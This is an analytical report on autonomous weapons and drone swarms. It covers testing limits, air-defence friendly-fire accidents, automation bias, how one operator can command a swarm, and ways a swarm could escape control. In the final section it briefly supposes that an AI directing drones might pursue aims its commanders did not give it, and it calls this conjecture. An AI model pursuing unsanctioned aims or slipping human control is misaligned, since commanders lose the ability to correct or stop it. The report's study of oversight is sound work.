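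Other tests have gone well. Two small autonomous boats from the shipbuilder HII completed sea trials that included tests in degraded conditions, according to Marine Technology News' *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026), which relays the company's announcement. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) reports that seven companies began testing uncrewed vessels at sea in the summer of 2026. In September, the Navy ordered 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels for around $40 million each, according to Ceder's *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026). At that price, the Navy is unlikely to put any of them through thousands of trials that risk a collision.

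### Updates that undo earlier tests

Test results apply only to the version of a weapon that was tested. CHIRP (2025), a British aviation safety programme, relays the official account of a civil drone that crashed during a test flight for updated flight-control software. The drone climbed, veered left, came down on two parked aircraft and was destroyed. The new software had commanded more thrust than level flight required. In a war, a company may send out new software every few weeks to keep up with enemy jamming, and each version could in principle need its own 30,000 trials.

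After a software update, how far earlier test results still apply depends on how the software is built. If engineers change only the radio code in a program whose parts are well separated, the earlier tests of target recognition are still strong evidence. If they retrain a neural network on new pictures, almost all of its internal numbers may change, and it may learn to recognise tanks under metal shells but get worse at recognising tractors. Repeating the old tests will catch some of these errors, but not those in situations that the old tests never covered.

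Software that keeps learning in the field is the hardest to predict, because it may soon differ from the version that was tested. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* notes that such learning can make a system both more accurate and less predictable. A US defence study quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) found existing methods "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". Armed forces can avoid this by forbidding learning in the field, but then they have to choose between a well-tested weapon that may not recognise new tanks and an updated one that has barely been tested.

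### How much harm before someone stops it?

Since failures will happen, their consequences matter as much as their probability. Scharre includes both in his definition of operational risk, and focuses particularly on a weapon's damage potential, which is the harm it could do after it starts to malfunction and before a person can correct it. This depends on how large its warhead is, what it targets, how much ammunition it carries, how fast and how far it can attack, and how long people need to notice the fault and react.

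Scharre compares weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking software. HARM is an American missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. If its software mistook civilian radars for enemy ones, it could hit only a radar in view during that flight, and the crew could then stop firing. A Harpy with the same fault could hit only one target too, but it would search a wide area for hours, and the crew might not be able to recall others already in the air. A reusable drone with several missiles could attack one wrong target after another until it ran out, if it needed no approval. If a person had to approve each target, they could prevent the first mistake or stop the drone after it.

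A malfunctioning weapon can do harm even without firing. Scharre compares an armed drone that no longer responds to commands with a mad guard dog. The drone's own side has to stay away from the area.

A commander who cannot make a weapon more predictable can still reduce its damage potential by giving it less ammunition, a smaller area or a shorter flight. Such limits are another reason automatic guns on warships worry people less than a drone that roams for a day. Scharre also multiplies the damage potential by the number of identical weapons in use, since copies of the same software may fail together.

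The sociologist Charles Perrow had a more pessimistic theory. In *Normal Accidents*, he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled one, each failure triggers the next so quickly that people have no time to step in. Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which Scharre retells:

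1. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor.
2. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water could not get through. A repair tag covered the warning light.
3. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. It then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too.

All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Each fault was minor and easy to prevent, but nobody had thought of this combination.

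Perrow's theory doesn't include an estimate of how often such accidents will happen, so it is of limited use to anyone deciding whether to buy a particular weapon. Nuclear power and aviation have also become much safer since 1979. Some of Perrow's critics studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited their good safety records to constant practice and a habit of reporting small mistakes. But air traffic controllers handle real traffic every day with nobody trying to cause a crash, whereas armed forces rarely fight major wars and face enemies who look for weak points. Some safety measures also make matters worse because, as Spazian and colleagues note, backup systems add complexity.

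The theory best fits weapons that are complex and tightly coupled, such as a large air-defence system that combines several radars, automatic identification and missiles that must launch within seconds. It fits a small drone that searches one field for ten minutes less well, because the drone is not very complex or tightly coupled to anything else. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) criticised the international debate for focusing on who is to blame when a machine attacks and neglecting the kind of accident the theory describes.

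### People are unpredictable too

Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that soldiers also make mistakes nobody foresaw, as Ramos's Rangers did in Afghanistan. If a machine attacks a wrong target once in 1,000 engagements and people do so once in 100 under the same conditions, anyone who prefers people has to justify 90 more mistakes over 10,000 engagements (100 rather than 10).

For some tasks, testing can probably show how an autonomous weapon will behave. A navy can test an automatic gun against target missiles and recorded radar tracks for years, and the sea around a ship is much the same in war as in testing. Scharre accepts that machines may outperform people in normal conditions.

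Elsewhere, soldiers and autonomous weapons are harder to compare because there are seldom good figures for either. Both do worse in unfamiliar places, but a puzzled soldier can wait, look again or ask. Engineers can program a weapon to hold fire when its confidence is low, but this doesn't help if the software labels static as an animal with 99.6 percent confidence.

The pattern of mistakes matters as well as the number. Different people in the same situation tend to make different mistakes, whereas a machine's mistakes might all happen in one afternoon over one town. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* notes that the law forbids attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and that it is hard to see how anyone could direct a very unpredictable weapon in this way. A low average error rate does not solve this problem if the weapon fails almost every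 time where a commander wants to use it.

Armed forces can also use a person and a machine together. A semi-autonomous drone can use the same recognition software as an autonomous one, with an operator who can reject the target. The operator makes the drone safer to the extent that they notice the software's mistakes.

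## Does a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

Armed forces often respond to worries about automatic weapons by saying that a person can stop them. Three air-defence accidents show how this safeguard can fail, and official inquiries reconstructed them in enough detail to separate the machine's errors from people's. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system twice misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and its crews didn't correct the error. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's radar was tracking correctly.

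### The Tornado

Before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, a Patriot missile system misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the Patriot's crew. The crew sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

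The computer had worked as programmed. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), its criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado didn't answer because its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

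The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly jet. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their battery had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before, and this must have increased their confidence in the system.

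The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would also have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile might have hit them. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after it was misclassified.

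### The F/A-18

After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. They left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but had crews put the launchers on standby. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how the new precaution failed in April 2003:

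1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

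The machine made the first error, and the tactical director made it worse by not knowing, or forgetting under pressure, that "ready" now meant "fire". The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement offers limited reassurance because they were all relying on the same kind of radar and software.

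An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight. He thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and probably never knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

### Why the crews trusted Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But the board also found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, whereas in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged.

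The board also blamed IFF, which had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many exercises, and the weak links between air-defence units. These faults matter for judging the crews, because even an alert and sceptical operator would have had trouble recognising the Tornado without a working IFF reply or a data link.

Hawley traces the problem back to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, but Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is far more likely. The Army therefore told crews at first not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they used it because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for anything else. The Army was pleased with the results, and afterwards it used less experienced crews and trained them less. In a briefing quoted in Government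 Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had weakened.

In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence training asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can. People who watch a system that almost always works become complacent and lose practice, and when something goes wrong they need time to work out what is happening. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Hawley has a stake in this conclusion, since he warned the Army about the problem in 1992 and it ignored him, but the Defense Science Board independently found the same excessive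 reliance on software.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by airliners and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis air-defence system, the most sophisticated in the world, detected the plane on radar almost immediately. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

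The ship's data tapes show the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian IFF code throughout. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) explains how the crew misidentified it. An operator's IFF set picked up replies from only one distance at a time, and he had to adjust that distance by hand as the aircraft moved. He left it set to the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds, probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and reported the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. Another man jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and the captain, William Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings, probably because its pilot was busy talking to air traffic control.

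When the airliner was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The large screens in front of Rogers did not display altitude, so he could not check the reports there. The officer who advised him on air threats could have checked them on his own console, but passed them on without looking. Rogers had already declined to fire at 20 miles. He fired at about 10 miles, three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the possible threat. The Airbus was then at nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing.

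The investigators could not fully explain the false reports. They suspected that under stress the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Cox (2018) argues instead, in *The Fog of War*, that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. On this account, Rogers asked about 4474 and was given correct data about the jet instead of the airliner. The investigators' timeline lends this some support. Less than two minutes before the launch, it lists track 4474 as an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported a speed of 445 knots for the supposed F-14, while the airliner was flying at about 380.

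The investigators concluded that people misread correct data from Aegis. In Cox's account, Aegis had the right data but reused a number in a way that made a mistake likely. In neither account did people trust the computer too much. The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data. His superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an unknown aircraft was still approaching and not answering.

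It was the captain of another ship, the frigate USS Sides, who trusted automation too much that day. He had correctly judged the contact to be an airliner. According to Cox, he kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accident inquiries cannot show how common automation bias is, because nobody investigates the many times people accept a machine's answer and nothing bad happens. Experiments can at least measure how readily people defer to a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

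After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some or all of the identifying features were hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

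People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. If the advice was wrong half the time, it would have contradicted about half of the first answers, which would mean that people changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

Trust in the algorithm varied with people's experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single score. The estimated chance that people would switch their answer after advice from an algorithm was 20 percent for those with the lowest score, rose to 25 percent as the score increased, and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. They explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make operators more likely to trust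 it too readily than no course would.

The rise from low to moderate experience supports this idea better than the fall at the top does. Horowitz and Kahn expected the most experienced people to rely on AI about as much as they should. But this group switched less often than people who knew nothing about AI, and switching is the right choice when the advice is correct. Their low rate of switching could therefore reflect either good judgment or stubbornness. The sample also had few real experts, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got full marks on the two knowledge questions.

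People followed a human adviser more often than an algorithm when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but followed the algorithm more often when the adviser was described as still in training. A warning that software is unfinished may therefore not make operators as cautious as one would hope.

The participants were members of the public, not missile crews, and they had reason to accept help because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. Horowitz and Kahn argue that nothing about the task should make soldiers answer differently. But a trained operator would presumably be better at it, and participants who did better in practice switched their answers a little less.

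Other experiments suggest that people defer even when the advice is worthless. In a simulated drone mission reported in 2024 by Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, a robot gave participants random advice about whom to kill. Participants usually reversed their choice when the robot's advice contradicted it, which made them less accurate. But training people against automation bias could increase algorithm aversion, the opposite error, which appeared in the West Point experiment.

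### Approving targets that software proposes

Patriot crews had to hurry because a missile might have been about to hit them. Officers who approve targets from a list usually face no such deadline. If they still approve quickly, the pressure comes from their workload and orders.

The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published a report based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army used its output widely even though a sample check had found it wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

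At about 20 seconds per name, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in three working days. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, the reviewers should have rejected about 3,700 people. Checking a target's sex would catch very few of these errors, because a man whom the software confused with a militant of the same name would pass.

All six officers were anonymous, and these figures depend on their testimony. The Israeli army confirmed that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It denied using AI to identify militants and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since overworked officers can rush a required examination. Records of how long each review took and how many names the reviewers rejected would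 show which account is more accurate.

The same records would help to judge the AI-assisted targeting reported in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The pace of an air campaign is by itself weak evidence of how carefully people checked the targets, because staff may have checked many of them months before the first strike.

### What helps

Hawley mainly recommends harder training. Before 2003, Patriot crews practised drills with known answers, so they did not know how to respond when something unfamiliar happened. The Army has since taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But as of 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. In tests of new software, crews still made the kind of mistake that led to the 2003 accidents, especially when events did not follow the script.

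After the Vincennes disaster, investigators proposed that live missile exercises include some target drones that fly like airliners, close to simulated attackers. The same method would work for target lists. An army could add names it knows to be wrong and count how many its reviewers reject.

Better displays would also help. Patriot's control station shows the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew cannot tell from a missile icon alone that a track barely met the criteria, or that a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would look the same. In his August 1988 review of the Vincennes investigation, Crowe suggested looking for a way to show on the large Aegis screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Software could also display a confidence score, but neural networks can give wrong answers with extremely high confidence, so a second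 source, such as another radar or a camera, is more useful. Operators could also record their own judgment before they see the machine's, as Horowitz and Kahn's participants did.

All this takes time, and delay can kill people too. After the F/A-18 accident, the US Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The crews shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, and that luckily no more missiles came. Commanders who approve strikes on buildings can usually wait.

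Supervisors also need to be able to refuse without being punished. The Patriot crews had the authority to hold fire, but their training discouraged them from using it. An officer who must approve a certain number of targets a day is similarly discouraged from refusing. Refusing too readily is also dangerous. Hawley accepts that in a mass ballistic missile attack, operators who insist on checking every track could be overwhelmed. In such an attack, people exercise most of their control beforehand, when they decide whether to switch on the automatic mode.

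## How can one person command a swarm?

One person can command a swarm only by leaving most decisions to the drones. The number left to the operator depends largely on how the drones coordinate. Most swarms rely on two kinds of radio link, one between the operator and the drones and one among the drones, and an enemy may jam either without cutting the other.

### Four ways to coordinate

The simplest arrangement is a central controller, a computer that collects position reports from every drone, calculates where each should go, and sends out the orders. The operator can direct the whole swarm or a single drone, and can see where every drone was when it last reported. If the link fails, each drone does what its designers chose in advance, such as hovering, flying home or finishing its last task. If the central computer fails, the whole swarm loses its coordination at once.

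A hierarchy of leaders needs less radio traffic. If 100 drones form ten groups, the operator can command ten leaders, and each leader divides the work among nine followers. The operator might tell one group to search a street, and would normally see the leader's summary rather than what each follower is doing. A group that loses contact with the operator can keep following its last order. If the leader crashes, the followers need a rule for replacing it.

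Drones can also divide tasks by auction. Suppose the operator wants a photograph of a bridge. Each drone estimates how long it would take to get there and broadcasts this as its bid, and the drone with the lowest bid goes. If their cameras give conflicting evidence about a fact, such as whether a road is blocked, the drones can vote and adopt the majority's answer. The operator sets the tasks and priorities but doesn't choose which drone does what, and may see the result without the reasons for it. If the operator's link fails, the drones can continue with the tasks they have. But if jamming splits them into two groups, each group may hold its own auction and send a drone to the same bridge.

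The fourth method needs no overall plan. In 1987 Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, published a way to animate a flock of birds without drawing each bird's path. Each simulated bird followed three rules:

- Steer away from neighbours that are too close.
- Match the speed and direction of nearby birds.
- Move towards the average position of nearby birds.

The birds flew as a flock, parted around obstacles and regrouped, although none of the rules mentions a flock. Researchers call group behaviour that arises this way emergent.

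An operator can influence such a swarm by changing the strength of the rules or adding another, such as an attraction to a point on the map. Commanding a particular drone is harder. The operator can see where the drones are if they report their positions, but no computer holds a plan showing where they will go next. Because each drone only has to sense its neighbours, the swarm carries on almost unchanged if the operator's link fails, which makes it hard to jam and also hard to stop.

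Many swarms combine these methods. A central computer may assign the tasks, for example, while each drone follows local rules to avoid collisions.

### How many robots can one person manage?

Researchers call this number the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably well without attention, and interaction time is roughly how long the operator then needs to deal with it:

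fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a drone needs 10 seconds of attention after every 60 seconds on its own, one operator can manage 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7 drones. After attending to the first drone, the operator spends 10 seconds on each of the other six and returns to the first just as its 60 seconds run out.

In practice, drones don't take turns so neatly. If both times vary randomly around these averages, as in the standard model of a queue, each drone waits about 16 seconds for the operator, and on average 1.3 of the seven are waiting at any moment. To keep the waits short, the operator has to manage fewer drones. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) adds that the formula ignores false alarms, which also take up the operator's time.

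Each drone also tends to need more attention as the fleet grows. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots and divided interaction time into four parts. The operator has to notice which robot needs help, recall what it was doing, decide what it should do next, and give the command. The first two parts should take longer with more robots. Users also redirected robots that weren't yet stuck and gave shorter tasks to robots they didn't trust, so the robots spent less time on their own than the researchers had first estimated.

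An operator can get around much of this limit by commanding groups instead of single drones. If one order directs ten drones and each group needs no more attention than a single drone did, the same operator can manage 70 drones. This can work well for searching an area, but it may help less with approving targets, because each target may need its own decision.

### Three seconds per strike

Suppose 100 drones search an area, each drone proposes a target every five minutes, and one operator has to approve every strike. The operator would get a proposal every 3 seconds on average. The Israeli officer who described checking Lavender's targets spent about 20 seconds on each. At that pace, one person could keep up with only 15 drones, and 100 drones would need seven people working without a pause. Allowing a minute per target would take 20 people, and the Patriot crew that mistakenly shot down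 the Tornado had about that long to decide.

The operator's workload at the busiest moments can also be much higher than the average. When a swarm reaches an enemy column, dozens of strike proposals may arrive within seconds, followed by none for an hour. But the workload depends more on the number of targets than on the number of drones. Software can merge several drones' sightings of the same vehicle, and a swarm searching open sea might find only two or three ships in a day. Approving every strike therefore remains feasible for some large swarms. An army could also hire more reviewers, but it would then lose some of the staff savings that made the swarm attractive.

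### The OFFSET exercises

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has spent years trying to increase the number of machines one person can command. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising automated systems, military drones used to need at least one operator each. DARPA's CODE programme then showed that one mission commander could supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. Another programme, OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. Two groups of contractors brought their swarms to mock towns on US military training grounds. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), one group tested its system over four years and aimed to show that a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

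The most detailed evidence about the commanders comes from the other group, led by Raytheon BBN. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied its two swarm commanders during the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The robots were small commercial drones and ground vehicles costing about $750 to $3,900 each. They had to search the mock town for intelligence, find a high-value target and secure it. The commander worked in a cinder-block building, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset displaying a model of the town.

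The commander seldom steered a robot. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan with several phases, and the commander triggered each phase when the time seemed right. The commander could also order a tactic, such as surveying a building. A central program called the dispatcher then picked suitable nearby robots, and each robot planned its own route. Robots temporarily lost contact when they had no line of sight to the radio base station.

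The researchers measured the commanders' workload by recording their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, software combined these measurements into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload. Only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3 percent, reached that level. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots.

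Overload was much more common at busy times. On 16 November, when important visitors came to watch, the team tried to keep as many robots moving as possible, and 16 percent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The commander sent out 74 real robots in that time. The team then added 30 simulated ones, which helped bring the total deployed to 103.

Technical faults seem to have burdened the commanders at least as much as the number of vehicles did. The longest overload, at four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was struggling to give orders to just 30 simulated vehicles. The other commander felt "red lined" when the dispatcher was unreliable and robots had to be picked one by one. On one such occasion, a mistake could have launched real drones near the safety crew. At another point, the team kept giving orders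 although position reports were at least half a minute late, which the commander recalled as "flying blind."

The 3 percent figure is less exact than it looks. The researchers expected visual workload to be a main part of the total, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so they used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The noise meter also broke down on every shift. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and practised with it for several hours a week, so a newly trained soldier would probably find the task harder. The commanders also had help from colleagues, who ran the dispatcher, changed batteries, watched for accidents and passed on instructions.

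The exercise also left out most of what makes a strike decision difficult. Nobody shot at the robots. The enemies, civilians and bombs were printed tags designed to be easy for cameras to read, and some tags could disable a robot over Bluetooth. A robot that read a tag looked up its meaning in a table and could respond automatically, so the commanders didn't have to judge whether each enemy was real. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition could increase the workload.

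Checking real targets would also require good pictures. In earlier exercises, live video was of little use because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots often lost contact. The study is good evidence that a skilled person can direct a search by about 100 robots, but little evidence that the same person could supervise attacks by 100 armed drones.

### Command by plan, area and veto

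A commander who can't approve every strike can still keep some control by making many of the decisions in a plan before the mission, when staff have time to check routes, target types and time limits. In *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams told The Engineer that the commander selects a "play", as a sports team might, and makes minor adjustments.

But plans can be hard to change once they are under way. One of the OFFSET commanders said there was no real way to amend a plan in response to new threats, and had to issue separate orders. The commander also found that starting a plan took little work but caused a lot of anxiety, because one wrong signal could have serious consequences.

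Commanding by area gives the swarm more freedom. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), which discusses tests at an earlier OFFSET exercise, describes a system in which the operator marks regions of interest on a tablet. Each drone continually adjusts its path so that the time the swarm spends over each region matches the operator's priorities. The drones share information directly with each other, and in the worst case the swarm performs as well as a single drone. The researchers had not yet measured how much attention this saves an operator who has other work to do.

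The commander of an armed swarm could confine attacks to a marked area, but this protects civilians only if someone has checked who is in the area and keeps checking. Two commanders can also divide an area between them. When the OFFSET commanders tried this on the last day, one felt less burdened, but the other felt more burdened because they had to talk to each other about anything near the boundary.

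Under a veto, the swarm announces each attack and carries it out unless the operator objects in time. This makes the drones supervised autonomous weapons, but it doesn't give the operator more time to think. The 100 drones in the earlier example propose 1,200 targets an hour, and an operator who takes 20 seconds over each can examine 180. The swarm then attacks the other 1,020 without anyone having examined them, whereas it wouldn't attack them if each strike needed approval.

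A veto over larger decisions is more practical. An operator may be unable to judge 1,200 targets but can still notice that something is wrong and stop all attacks north of a river. Another DARPA competition, in which robots searched underground for objects, suggests that this ability is useful. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that had planned for very little human involvement. At the team's first event, the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong kind of object or the wrong place. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, though small improvements to the display later reduced it drastically.

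An operator also loses the veto if an enemy jams the radio link. Designers can make the drones hold fire whenever a regular signal from the operator stops, but then an enemy can halt the attack by jamming. Armies that expect heavy jamming will be tempted to leave this safeguard out.

Commanders can combine these methods and keep individual approval for the hardest cases. For example, a swarm might attack warships in an empty stretch of sea unless a person vetoes the attack, but need approval to attack anything near a harbour. This reduces the number of decisions to what a person can handle, provided the software recognises which cases are hard.

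### The Pentagon's new control software

On 19 November 2026, the Pentagon announced progress on software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays the announcement, the software lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles across several domains, such as air and sea. It should work with vehicles from different manufacturers, so that units can use large numbers of cheap drones as one force.

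The project began in January as a contest with up to $100 million in awards. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which helps run it, wants software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said people should be able to command in plain language instead of "clicking through menus". He also said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

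The second aim is probably harder to achieve. Olsen and Wood found that giving commands took up only a small part of the time people spent on each robot, so plain language may save less effort than it seems to. It can also be ambiguous. A commander who says "stop anything crossing the bridge" may want a roadblock, while the software prepares an attack. If the software showed the commander its interpretation before any vehicle moved, the commander could catch some of these misunderstandings, though each order would take a few seconds longer.

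The Pentagon says it will publish the results when the contest ends. The November announcement promises less work for operators, but gives no figures for how many vehicles one person controlled or how often the software misunderstood an order.

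## How could a large swarm get out of control?

An operator who directs many drones with one order can also lose control of many at once. This could happen in four ways:

- The drones do something that nobody intended, although nobody has interfered with them.
- The radio link fails, so the operator can no longer redirect or stop them.
- An enemy deceives them or takes them over.
- An AI that directs them pursues aims its commanders did not give it.

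Drones often lose their communication links or are deceived in war, though nearly all the known cases involve drones flown singly. Researchers have seen group behaviour go wrong in tests with small unarmed robots. No AI is known to have used weapons for aims of its own, so that possibility remains conjecture.

### One flaw in a thousand copies

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of attacking the wrong object during the mission. If the drones err independently, one errs per mission on average. Thirty-seven percent of missions have no errors, and only about one in nine million has ten or more.

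Now suppose that each drone has the same chance of error, but the cause is a flaw in the software they all carry. In 999 missions out of 1,000, nothing goes wrong, but in the remaining one, all 1,000 drones attack the wrong objects. The average is still one error per mission.

A shared flaw is also much harder to find in tests. If errors are independent, each test flight of a 1,000-drone swarm counts as 1,000 trials, so three flights without an error are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 0.1 percent. With a shared flaw, the drones all pass or fail together, so each flight counts as only one trial. The army would need about 3,000 flights without an error to show the same thing, which would take 12 years at one flight every working day.

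Real swarms fall somewhere in between. Drones with the same software see different things, so a flaw triggered only by burning vehicles affects only the drones that encounter one. But nightfall, a change of date or a bad update reaches every drone at about the same time. A fault of this kind shut down the computers of eight F-22 fighters when they crossed the International Date Line. Drones can also pass errors to each other. If one labels a bus as a rocket launcher and the others accept the label, several may attack the bus.

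### Groups that behave unlike their members

A swarm may not do what its designers expect, even if every drone works correctly. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) describes flights of ten small unarmed drones near Bordeaux. Each drone adjusted its course to its two most influential neighbours. One setting controlled how strongly it matched their direction, and another how strongly it moved towards them. Raising the first setting changed the drones from a loose cluster heading in all directions into a group flying in one direction. This change happened over a narrow range of settings, within which small disturbances had large effects.

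Simulations predicted the greatest sensitivity at settings of 0.05 to 0.075, but outdoors the range was 0.1 to 0.2, probably because the simulations oversimplified how drones fly. In simulations with 20 drones, the range moved to settings about twice as high. An army that tuned a swarm for ten drones and then doubled its size could therefore get different behaviour from the same software. The real drones also took about 5 seconds to line up but 15 to loosen again, so reversing a command may not undo its effect as quickly as the command produced it.

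Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested how broken robots affect a swarm. Ten small wheeled robots moved together towards an infrared beacon. When two of them failed completely, the others treated them as obstacles and always got away. When two lost only their motors, they kept signalling, which attracted the others and held them back. The swarm broke down completely in four of ten such runs.

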